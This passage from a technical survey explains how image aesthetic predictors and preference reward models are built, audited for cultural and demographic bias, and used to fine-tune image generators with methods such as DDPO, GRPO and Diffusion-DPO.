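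| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The WikiArt scores differ even more sharply between painters. Édouard Cortès, who painted city streets, had 208 of 214 works score 6.5 or higher, and Antoine Blanchard, another painter of cityscapes, had 168 of 170. Picasso had 1 of 762, and Warhol and Dalí had none. No abstract painting, out of 4,968, scored as high as 6.

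For the web images, the team searched captions for words that describe groups of people. They compared how often each word appeared in the captions of images scoring 6.5 or above with how often it would appear there by chance. The most overrepresented term was "woman" or "women", which occurred in 15,706 of these captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. "Gay" occurred in 102 of the captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were overrepresented, while words for Jews and Muslims were underrepresented.

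Taylor and colleagues caution that the measure is relative, so it can hide huge differences in numbers. The searches for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants got the same result, though one matched 9,617 high-scoring captions and the other 26. They also caution that words for Asian and African people did better than "Caucasian" or "European", but that this may only be because people who caption a picture of a white person rarely mention that the person is white. Another problem is that the predictor doesn't use the captions. The word "woman" may simply go with kinds of picture that score well, such as posed portraits, and the comparison can't show whether a picture of a woman outscores an otherwise similar picture of a man. Whatever its cause, the imbalance still matters to anyone who trains on the 6.5+ subset.

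The high-scoring web images were also concentrated on fewer sites, with 25 websites supplying 52 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for the top 25 sites in the whole dataset. Many of the top sites for high-scoring images, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are places where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

### Who taught the predictor

To find out where these patterns might come from, Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from public traces. In an unlisted YouTube video, which they found by searching LAION's chat server, Schuhmann says he built the predictor alone.

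Sixty percent of the training images are AVA's contest photographs. Taylor and colleagues infer that the voters were mostly Western, since the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online when they voted. Another 34 percent are AI-generated images from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset. Volunteers in online AI-art communities made and rated these images, and the 50 most active supplied 87 percent of the ratings. The dataset's documentation warns that their taste will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric, etc." The last 6 percent are the logos, which 18 volunteers rated.

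In both volunteer datasets, the median image has only one rating. An AVA score averages about 200 votes, yet it appears to count no more in training than one volunteer's rating of a logo. The scores also measure different things, because the volunteers rated how much they liked an image, while the contest voters judged a photograph as an entry on a theme. A strong entry for "Despair" may have a lower score than a mediocre one for a cheerful theme, but the predictor is trained on both scores as if they were comparable. Taylor and colleagues think this may lead the predictor to penalize dark moods, though they did not test that directly.

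Schuhmann settled the remaining choices by eye. He tried more complex networks, some with slightly lower errors, but kept the weighted sum because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to him. He also judged by his own taste that each dataset should go into the training data once. Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed the predictor to suit one man's taste. That fairly describes how he made the decisions but probably overstates his effect on the scores, because the models he chose among had all learned from other people's ratings. He acknowledged that the work was rough, and in the video he asked for volunteers to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

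### Bias, or a tool for photographs used on statues?

Taylor and colleagues interpret the museum scores as an imperial gaze, a judgment of the world's art by white Western taste. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures. Their counts allow a rough check, because the museum holds many European objects that are not flat.

Of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts, 12 scored at least 6. The same rate would give about two in the African, Oceanian and ancient American department and about four in the Egyptian one. The actual counts are zero and three, and differences that small could easily be chance. Islamic art did better than European sculpture, with 15 from a much smaller collection, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of any department. A catalog photograph of a marble head on a gray background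 seems to score badly regardless of who carved it. So even a count of zero is weak evidence of a bias against a particular culture.

The scores of the flat pictures are harder to explain without cultural bias. The Asian Art department had 60 high-scoring images, the same as the number of Japanese woodblock prints. None of the department's Chinese landscape paintings reached 6.5, and neither did any of the Islamic department's manuscript paintings, which are flat and full of people. A fair test would compare pictures of the same kind, such as landscapes on paper, across traditions. Taylor and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much cultural bias would remain.

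They suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism, and trace this to the photographs in its training data. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four image scorers including this one, describes that result as the closest to its own. But photorealism doesn't quite fit the scores either. The museum's European paintings have a higher median than its photographs. On WikiArt, Impressionism scored as high as Realism (5.89 and 5.87), and Hokusai's prints don't look like photographs. The high-scoring images show a recognizable scene, usually a street, a landscape or a face, in a style that has long been popular. The training photographs could well have produced that pattern, but so could CLIP or the volunteers' ratings, and nobody has separated their effects. A first step that needs little compute would be to retrain the predictor on each dataset alone and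 rescore the museum's images.

Stable Diffusion's developers used a lower cutoff of 5, which is much less severe on modern art. More than half of the works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí would have passed, but fewer than half of the abstract paintings. In the museum, only four departments have medians above 5: European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and a private collection of mainly European art. This cutoff would still have thinned out African, Egyptian and Islamic art, leaving a generator fewer examples to learn from, whether the culture or the gray background caused the low scores.

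### Predictors that write a critique first

Some later predictors generate a written assessment of an image before scoring it. Ke, Ye and colleagues (2023) took a step in this direction in *VILA*, training a model on photographers' written comments because they thought ratings alone oversimplify what people see. *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that existing aesthetic models could separate good images from bad ones when the gap was wide, but that language models that accept images did much better when it was narrow. The researchers attributed this advantage to reasoning.

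Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty*, built a predictor of this kind called Aes-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small language model that accepts images, in two stages. In the first, they had a stronger commercial model write critiques of images under five headings: light and shadow, mood and narrative, composition, color, and exposure. They filtered out critiques with mistakes, added each image's real score at the end, and trained Aes-R1 to imitate these scored critiques.

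The second stage was reinforcement learning. Aes-R1 wrote several critiques and scores for each image and earned a reward with two parts. Leaving out a small constant, the reward for giving image $i$ the score $o$ when people's average was $s$ is

$$r=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sqrt{P_{ij}}+e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{o-s}{\sigma}\right)^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that Aes-R1's scores give to the correct order of images $i$ and $j$. The formula for $P_{ij}$ is essentially Thurstone's. The first part rewards ranking the images correctly, and the second rewards accurate scores. VisualQuality-R1, a similar predictor that learned only from rankings, shows why both are useful. After training on the same images, it ranked images nearly as well as Aes-R1, but its scores were badly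 spaced.

Across five collections of rated images, Aes-R1's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with people's, compared with 0.43 for the model it started from, 0.50 for NIMA and 0.60 for Q-Insight, another predictor that reasons before scoring. Aes-R1 was trained on only 15,000 images, and it also had the highest correlation on PARA and AADB, two collections it had not trained on. On AVA, where NIMA is strongest, Aes-R1 did only slightly better, with 0.67 to NIMA's 0.61.

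It's less clear that the critiques are responsible for this result. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, the average correlation was still 0.63. That version's explanations were generic and superficial, so training on critiques mainly improved the explanations. It raised the correlation on AVA and one other collection but lowered it on the remaining three.

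A good critique is still useful to a photographer who wants to know what to fix. In the researchers' example, people had scored a picture of a hatching chick 0.61 out of 1. Other models gave it 0.82 to 0.91 with hardly any criticism, while Aes-R1 gave it 0.59 and wrote that it was competent but lacked emotional impact. But the critique doesn't show why the voters scored the chick as they did, because the commercial model had to write critiques that matched a verdict of bad, fair or good. It was finding plausible reasons for a conclusion already reached, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did when they explained their choice of stockings. The verdict was also still an average. For the "Faceless" photograph, the score that earns the most reward for accuracy is 5.46 out of 10, even if the critique explains perfectly why half the voters laughed.

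## How are reward models built from votes on generated images?

LAION's aesthetic predictor ranks all images along one fixed direction in CLIP's space, whatever prompt they came from. A preference reward model takes the prompt as a second input and learns from people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. In the simplest design, the score of image $y$ for prompt $x$ is

$$s(x,y)=\tau\,E_{\text{text}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(y),$$

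where the two $E$ terms are CLIP's lists of numbers for the prompt and the image, and $\tau$ is a constant. The prompt now sets the direction, so a picture of a foggy harbor can score well for "a foggy harbor" and badly for "a birthday party". CLIP does this before anyone trains it on votes, but its score mostly reflects how well the picture matches the words. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts both lists until the score also reflects which pictures people like.

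ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 established this approach in 2023. Reward models built on language models that accept images have largely replaced them, though *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) still uses PickScore alongside a newer reward model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard.

### Instructions to the raters

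In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labeling company. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people had typed into Stable Diffusion. Each prompt had four to nine images. An annotator rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst. In two months, the annotators produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.

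Under the annotators' written guide for hard cases, "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment" for most tasks, although an image that clearly matches the prompt better can win if its other faults are slight. Fidelity mostly meant an absence of mistakes. For example, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils. Anyone can state these rules, but they mattered a lot at the time because about 21 percent of the images had missing, duplicated or misshapen body parts. Much of what ImageReward could learn from these rankings was therefore how to spot defects.

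Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, gave users no criteria for judging images. They built a web app in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images and clicked the one they preferred, or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The researchers also tried showing four images, and two images without the option of a tie, but users were less engaged and agreed less with each other. The reward model, PickScore, was trained on 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 unpaid users found through social media.

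Of these datasets, Pick-a-Pic comes closest to recording tacit preferences, because the person choosing knows what they had in mind even if they left it out of the prompt. It also keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could study the histories of 631 people separately.

*Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses 798,090 choices made by 57 contractors with no special training in art. They ranked images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Their guide told them to prefer a much better-looking image even if the other one matched the prompt better, and to use the prompt only to decide close calls. In the guide's example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a cat with elf ears ranks above a badly distorted picture. The team did not record who made each choice, so the data can't show whether a split vote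 reflects a settled difference in taste or carelessness.

Suppose someone asks for a horned cat and gets two images, a charming cat without horns and a plain cat with horns. HPSv2's guide favors the charming cat, while ImageReward's favors the plain one if neither image has a serious defect. On Pick-a-Pic, the choice depends on why that user wanted the image. All three datasets would record the choice as a preference.

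Two years later, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each of its new pairs. Raters were told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and "choose the one you prefer", and were warned not to consider only the match to the text. To qualify, they had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This excludes careful raters whose taste differs from the artists' as well as careless ones.

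### Accuracy on new votes

The table shows results from Ma and colleagues on how often each model picks the image that people preferred in comparisons held back from training. Random guessing would score 50 percent, except on Pick-a-Pic, where half credit for ties raises the score to 56.8 percent.

| Model | Starting model | Training comparisons | ImageReward votes | Pick-a-Pic votes | HPSv2 votes | HPSv3 votes |
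|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | none (ratings) | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | about 130,000 | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 645,090 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | about 1.5 million | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

ImageReward uses BLIP, a relative of CLIP, to combine the prompt with the image before computing a score. Qwen2-VL-7B is an older version of the model that Aes-R1 started from.

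HPSv2 correctly predicts 83 percent of votes like those it was trained on, but only 66 percent of ImageReward's. Most of that difference is probably because HPSv2's own pairs are easier to judge. Wu and colleagues compared images from nine generators of very uneven quality. Their raters agreed 93 percent of the time when choosing between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65 percent of the time between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. One image is clearly better in so many pairs that the prompt hardly matters. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and still gets 76.8 percent right, close to the 78.1 percent rate at which two raters agreed. On Pick-a-Pic, the same predictor does no better than guessing.

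### The limit set by disagreement

No model can predict every vote when people disagree. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first image, a model does best by predicting the majority's choice, which matches a share $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the votes. Two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If every pair of images split voters 78 to 22, two people would agree about 66 percent of the time, and the best possible model would be right 78 percent of the time. A model can therefore predict other people's votes more accurately than a typical person without judging images any better.

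But the same rate of agreement could arise from a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin tosses, and a perfect model would then be right only 66 percent of the time. In general, if two people agree at rate $a$, the highest possible accuracy $L$ satisfies

$$a\;\le\;L\;\le\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{a-\frac12}{2}}.$$

Xu and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 65.3 percent of the time, so the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting ImageReward's votes is between 65 and 78 percent. A model that gets 70 percent right could already be at that limit or could have considerable room to improve. For HPSv2's votes, the 78.1 percent agreement puts the limit between 78 and 87 percent. Wu and colleagues also found that one rater agreed with the raters' average ranking 85.0 percent of the time, so HPSv2 and HPSv3 are probably close to the limit on those votes.

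The figures for ImageReward are less reliable. They come from only 40 prompts. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2 percent of the time, more often than the annotators did. Xu and colleagues report that an annotator agreed with the majority only 53.9 percent of the time, which is hard to explain because a person should agree with the majority at least as often as with another individual.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives better evidence that the votes, more than the model, limit accuracy. They trained HPSv3's much larger model on each of the older datasets alone. Trained on Pick-a-Pic's votes, it reached 70.6 percent accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, compared with PickScore's 70.5. Trained on ImageReward's votes, it reached 65.5 percent on ImageReward's test, compared with ImageReward's 65.1. Trained on HPSv2's votes, it did slightly worse than HPSv2. Starting from a better model therefore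 added almost nothing when the votes stayed the same. Adding votes from other sources raised the Pick-a-Pic result to 72.8 percent, so 70.6 was not the limit on that test.

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices 70.5 percent of the time, while their human experts did so 68.0 percent of the time. The test had only 500 examples, so the gap could easily be chance. The experts were also friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the users had been hoping for. A fairer standard would be how often users repeat their own choices, which the team did not measure.

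### Leaving out the close calls

One way to deal with disagreement among raters is to discard the pairs they disagree on. Ma and colleagues did this with their own raters' votes, training only on pairs with at least 95 percent confidence. They don't make clear how they calculated confidence. In one of their examples, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98, while in another, 94.7 percent agreed and it was 0.95. In any case, an evenly split pair would be excluded.

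This filter removes many careless clicks, but it also removes the pairs that reveal most about differences in taste. If half the viewers prefer an austere portrait and half a lush one, the filter drops that pair but keeps a sharp portrait paired with a blurry one. HPSv3 will still give the austere and lush portraits different scores, but it has to extrapolate from pairs that nearly everyone agreed on. Ma and colleagues had enough votes on each pair that they could have trained on the actual split instead, much as PickScore treats a tie as half a vote for each image.

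But the filter covers only part of HPSv3's training data. Of the 1.52 million pairs, 652,000 passed it, and the team used a separate model to select another 250,000 from HPSv2's data. The remaining 620,000, or 41 percent, came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the image generator Midjourney, with no such agreement check. Contested tastes can enter through these votes, but usually as one person's choice, with no sign that others would disagree. The Midjourney users picked one image out of four, so their choices also depend on the other three.

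HPSv3 represents uncertainty by giving each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide curve pulls the predicted vote toward 50 percent. Using curves improved accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and by less than one point on the other three sets of votes.

Ma and colleagues also filtered the photographs they included as examples of high quality, using an aesthetic predictor to choose 57,759 from about 5 million. They had first tried the publicly available predictor but found that it was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained their own on 20,000 newly rated images. That bias fits the museum audit, in which European paintings had a higher median score than photographs.

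### Pretty pictures of the wrong thing

When two images differ in both beauty and content, a reward model can often predict the vote from beauty alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that shortcut by keeping the image the same and changing the prompt. A reward model passes if it scores the prompt that correctly describes the image higher than one that doesn't, and random guessing passes half the time.

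ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 54 to 57 percent of the time on Winoground, a test in which the two descriptions arrange the same things differently, and 50 to 52 percent of the time on WhatsUp, a test about where objects are. HPSv3 scored 67 percent on Winoground and 86 percent on WhatsUp. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model not trained on these votes, scored higher on both, with 83 and 97 percent.

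Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens a model's ability to understand images. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting model, but Ma and colleagues say they used the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the measured decline may be a difference between the two Qwen models. However, Su and colleagues also trained a smaller model on ImageReward's votes and saw the same decline. Changing fewer of the model's weights helped only slightly, and averaging its weights from before and after training did not help.

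To solve this, they mixed ordinary votes with comparisons of two prompts for the same image, which they could make from existing tests without new raters. The resulting reward model predicted votes about as well as earlier ones and performed much better at image understanding. When it was used to choose the best of several generated images, accuracy on prompts with specified objects, colors and positions rose by 4 percent on average.

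Some of the older models gave the prompt more weight than others. ImageReward picked the correct description over one that swapped two objects' properties 84 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for PickScore. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) attributes ImageReward's greater emphasis on the prompt to its annotators, who explicitly rated how well each image matched its prompt. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because ImageReward processes the prompt and image together and PickScore does not.

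### One overall judgment or many specific ones?

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, AIES 2024) found that asking people about each quality of an image separately does not reliably help, even though a single vote can mix several qualities together. The study used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve specific qualities, such as whether the image was distorted, captivating or funny, and then combined them into an overall score.

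The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the twelve-quality model did, and its training data would have cost less to collect. The team then used each model to select its highest-scoring images from a newly generated set and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the twelve-quality model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. They were unsure even more often about most individual qualities, including in 62.5 percent of cases when asked which image was more captivating.

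To find out why the detailed approach had failed, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial verdict that depended on exactly three known qualities. A model trained on those three did better than the direct model, while one trained on the other qualities did much worse. Detailed feedback is therefore useful to someone who already knows which qualities matter, but when a preference is tacit, the raters can't say which ones do. A significant weakness of this evidence is that an AI model supplied the scores for the individual qualities. The first experiment may have failed because that model was bad at judging what people find captivating.

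*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the single score with a rubric of weighted, written criteria, on the grounds that a single score is hard to interpret and easy to exploit.

### Explanations that have to convince a second model

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before it chooses between two images, as Aes-R1 does before it scores one. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, found that about 10 percent of their model's answers contradicted its own explanation. They tried to fix this with a second model, the "listener", which gets the images, the prompt and the explanation, but not the final answer. The first model's reward in training was

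$$r=r_{\text{format}}+\tfrac12\,r_{\text{correct}}+\tfrac12\max(0,\;p-\tfrac12),$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ and $r_{\text{correct}}$ are 1 if the answer has the right format and matches the human choice, and 0 otherwise. The listener's probability for the image that people preferred is $p$. An explanation that brings the listener to 90 percent confidence in that image earns an extra 0.2, and one that leaves it undecided earns nothing.

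The listener raised accuracy only from 67.2 to 67.4 percent on ImageReward's test, but from 72 to 76 percent on 5,139 pairs that came from newer generators and on which human voters mostly agreed. Contradictions fell from 10.1 to 8.3 percent.

The most informative test replaced the whole explanation with the sentence "I have finished thinking." The accuracy of the model trained without a listener went from 72 to 73 percent, so its explanations had little effect on its choices. The accuracy of the model trained with a listener fell from 76 to 70 percent, so that model did rely on its explanations. People in the choice-blindness experiments did worse, since they defended faces they had not chosen. But the listener was the same model before training, and an explanation it rates highly may still not be the reason people preferred the image.

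Gambashidze and colleagues also trained a model on ImageReward's data to rate individual images. It gave most pictures from newer generators the maximum score and could hardly tell them apart. The old ratings came from pictures with many obvious defects, so they were little help in choosing between two pictures without such defects.

### Reward models in 2026

Some of the strongest open reward models now reason before they judge. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that predicted human choices better than every open model that only outputs a score on Multimodal RewardBench 2, GenAI-Bench and EditReward Bench. It also came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025 that their makers have since surpassed. A version built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did better than the earlier score-only models, so the gain did not depend on a newer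 starting model.

Other benchmarks test narrower skills. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 365 pairs in which one image came from the correct prompt and the other from an altered version. General-purpose models judge each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, in case they favor one position as the stocking shoppers did. People can check the correct answer for these pairs. When both images match the prompt, the only available answer is which one people chose, so a benchmark built from those choices has the same limit as the training votes.

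## How is an image generator trained to raise such a score?

A reward model only scores existing images, so to get better ones, developers train the generator to produce images that score higher. Some of the main methods use only a single score for each image. Others use the reward model to calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. Still others train the generator directly on people's votes, without a reward model.

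Suppose someone types "a foggy harbor" and a generator produces four images: a golden sunrise through mist, some fishing boats, a bare gray pier, and a smear in which the boats blur into the water. A reward model gives the sunrise 2.0, the boats 1.2, the pier 0.8 and the smear 0. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that, between the sunrise and the pier, 77 percent of people would choose the sunrise and 23 percent the pier.

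### The price of drifting from the original generator

Many of these methods start from the same goal, which is to raise the average score without moving too far from the original generator. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x_0$ for a finished image, $p_\theta$ for the probabilities with which the generator produces each image, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen copy of the original. The goal is to maximize

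$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{x_0}p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}.$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero when the two generators produce each image with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

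Pretend that the four harbors are the only possible images and that the original generator produces each of them a quarter of the time. Its average score is 1.0. A generator that always produced the sunrise would average 2.0, but its KL divergence would be $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta=1$ that leaves 0.61, which is worse than not training at all. The best generator is

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta},$$

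where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It produces the sunrise 53 percent of the time, the boats 24, the pier 16 and the smear 7, and it earns 1.25 after the penalty. If Luce's choice axiom held, these would also be the shares of people who picked each image out of the four. With $\beta=0.2$, the sunrise's share rises to 98 percent. With no penalty, the best generator produces nothing but sunrises, although the scores themselves predict that many people would rather have the pier.

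A real generator can produce far too many images for anyone to calculate this ideal mixture, so developers have to approach it indirectly.

### Making every step of a good image more likely

A diffusion model may take 50 steps to turn noise into an image. Calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular image is impractical because countless chains of steps could end in that image. But the probability of a single step has an exact formula, because the usual sampler predicts a slightly cleaner image and adds a little random noise from a bell curve.

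Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated denoising as a series of decisions, like the movements of the robot Hopper. At each step the generator receives the prompt, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$, and its decision is the cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. It earns nothing until the end, when the reward model scores the finished image. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), changes the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

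$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

The term after the sum sign is the change in the weights that makes one step more likely. The score multiplies this change by 2.0 for each step toward the sunrise and by 0 for each step toward the smear.

As written, the formula also makes the mediocre pier more likely, because its score is above zero. Adding 5 to every score would make the smear more likely too, even though the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. With unlimited samples these effects would cancel, because the images can't all become more likely at once, but with four samples they add a lot of noise.

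Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 common animals, with LAION's aesthetic predictor as the reward. The generator's naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings. The researchers also rewarded small file sizes, which are hard to ask for in a prompt, and the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left.

In another experiment, a language model that accepts images described each picture, and the reward was how well the description matched the prompt. Before training, the generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". DDPO can only favor good images that the generator already produces now and then, so training on that prompt alone would probably never have improved the results. The generator got better at it because the researchers trained it on easier prompts at the same time.

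*DPOK* (2023), from the same month, describes a similar method that adds a KL penalty. According to Black and colleagues, its developers used only ImageReward's score and mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt, while DDPO trained a single generator on up to 398 prompts at once.

### Comparison within a group

Newer methods mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers first applied to language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports explosive growth since mid-2025, including in video, speech and 3D models. GRPO replaces each image's score with its position relative to other images from the same prompt:

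$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The four harbor images' scores have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.72, so the normalized scores are +1.39 for the sunrise, +0.28 for the boats, −0.28 for the pier and −1.39 for the smear. Training makes the steps that led to the first two images more likely and the steps that led to the other two less likely. Adding 5 to every raw score now changes nothing. But if all four images had the same score, there would be nothing to learn from them.

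For each step of each image, the quantity to maximize is

$$\min\big(\rho\,a_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,a_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is how many times more likely the step has become since the generator produced the image. The clip function cuts $\rho$ off at $1+\varepsilon$ for good images and at $1-\varepsilon$ for bad ones, so one batch of images can't push the generator very far. Because each step adds noise from a bell curve, the KL penalty for a step is also simple. It is the squared distance between the next images that the trained and original generators predict, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

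Many recent generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the model predicts a velocity, the direction from the image toward the noise. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image and there are no alternatives to try at each step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, both solve this by adding noise at every step and correcting the direction so that the overall distribution of images at each noise level stays the same.

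Liu and colleagues also found that they could train on lower-quality images, using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colors, but GRPO depends only on which images were better than the others. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place objects correctly raised its score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions, from 63 to 95 percent. Training on PickScore raised the model's PickScore on new prompts from 21.72 to 23.31.

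The two teams disagree about the KL penalty. Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it and leave it out by default. Liu and colleagues reached a slightly higher PickScore without it (23.41), but their generator then produced images in a single style, and nearly the same picture from different starting noise. These findings may be compatible, because removing the penalty also barely changed the measures of image quality in Liu and colleagues' PickScore experiment. It reduced variety, which a score that rates one image at a time can't detect. More recent work such as *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes the penalty in its formula.

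These methods share the weakness of applying the final score equally to every step. All the steps toward the sunrise get +1.39, including any that made the image worse. Such errors average out only over many images. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first steps are too noisy to have much connection with the final score and that the last ones mostly adjust details. Its method, SGPO, uses the preference score only in the middle steps.

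### Following the score's gradient back to the pixels

The methods above treat the reward model as a black box that returns one number per image. But a reward model is a neural network, so a developer can calculate how its score would change if any single pixel became slightly brighter. For a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, that gives 786,432 numbers instead of one. The chain rule of calculus then turns them into changes to the generator's weights:

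$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}.$$

The last factor gives the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, and the other factor converts them into changes in the weights. The four harbors don't need to be compared. The gradient might point toward warmer light in the pier image and sharper hulls in the smeared one, and either image would be useful for training even if the generator had never produced the sunrise.

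The finished image depends on the weights at every denoising step, so the computer has to keep a record of the whole chain of steps to calculate the gradient. Three methods from 2023 handle this differently. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, runs most of the chain without keeping a record. It stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, and passes the gradient back through that prediction alone. DRaFT can pass the gradient back through the whole chain or only through its last few steps. AlignProp saves memory by recomputing parts of the chain when it needs them, and it randomly varies how far back the gradient goes.

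Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, call this approach highly effective, but add that memory use and exploding gradients limit it to the later steps, when little noise is left. That may restrict what the approach can change, because a picture's layout mostly forms early. The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out a person's verdict or a simple count of objects, though a policy gradient can use either.

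The greater danger is that training can follow the gradient directly to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a faint texture raises the score for no good reason. A policy gradient can favor that texture only after the generator produces it by chance, whereas the reward's gradient shows how to change the image to add it. LAION's aesthetic predictor is an extreme case, because its gradient would push all four harbor images toward the same direction in CLIP's space, whatever they showed.

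### Learning from the votes without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on pairs of images. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models that rests on a piece of algebra. Rearranging the formula for the best generator $p^*$ gives the score in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x_0,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

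Calculating $Z(c)$ would require adding up every possible image. But it is the same for all images from one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so $Z(c)$ cancels. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability that a winner $x^w$ beats a loser $x^l$ is

$$P(x^w\text{ beats }x^l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p^*(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

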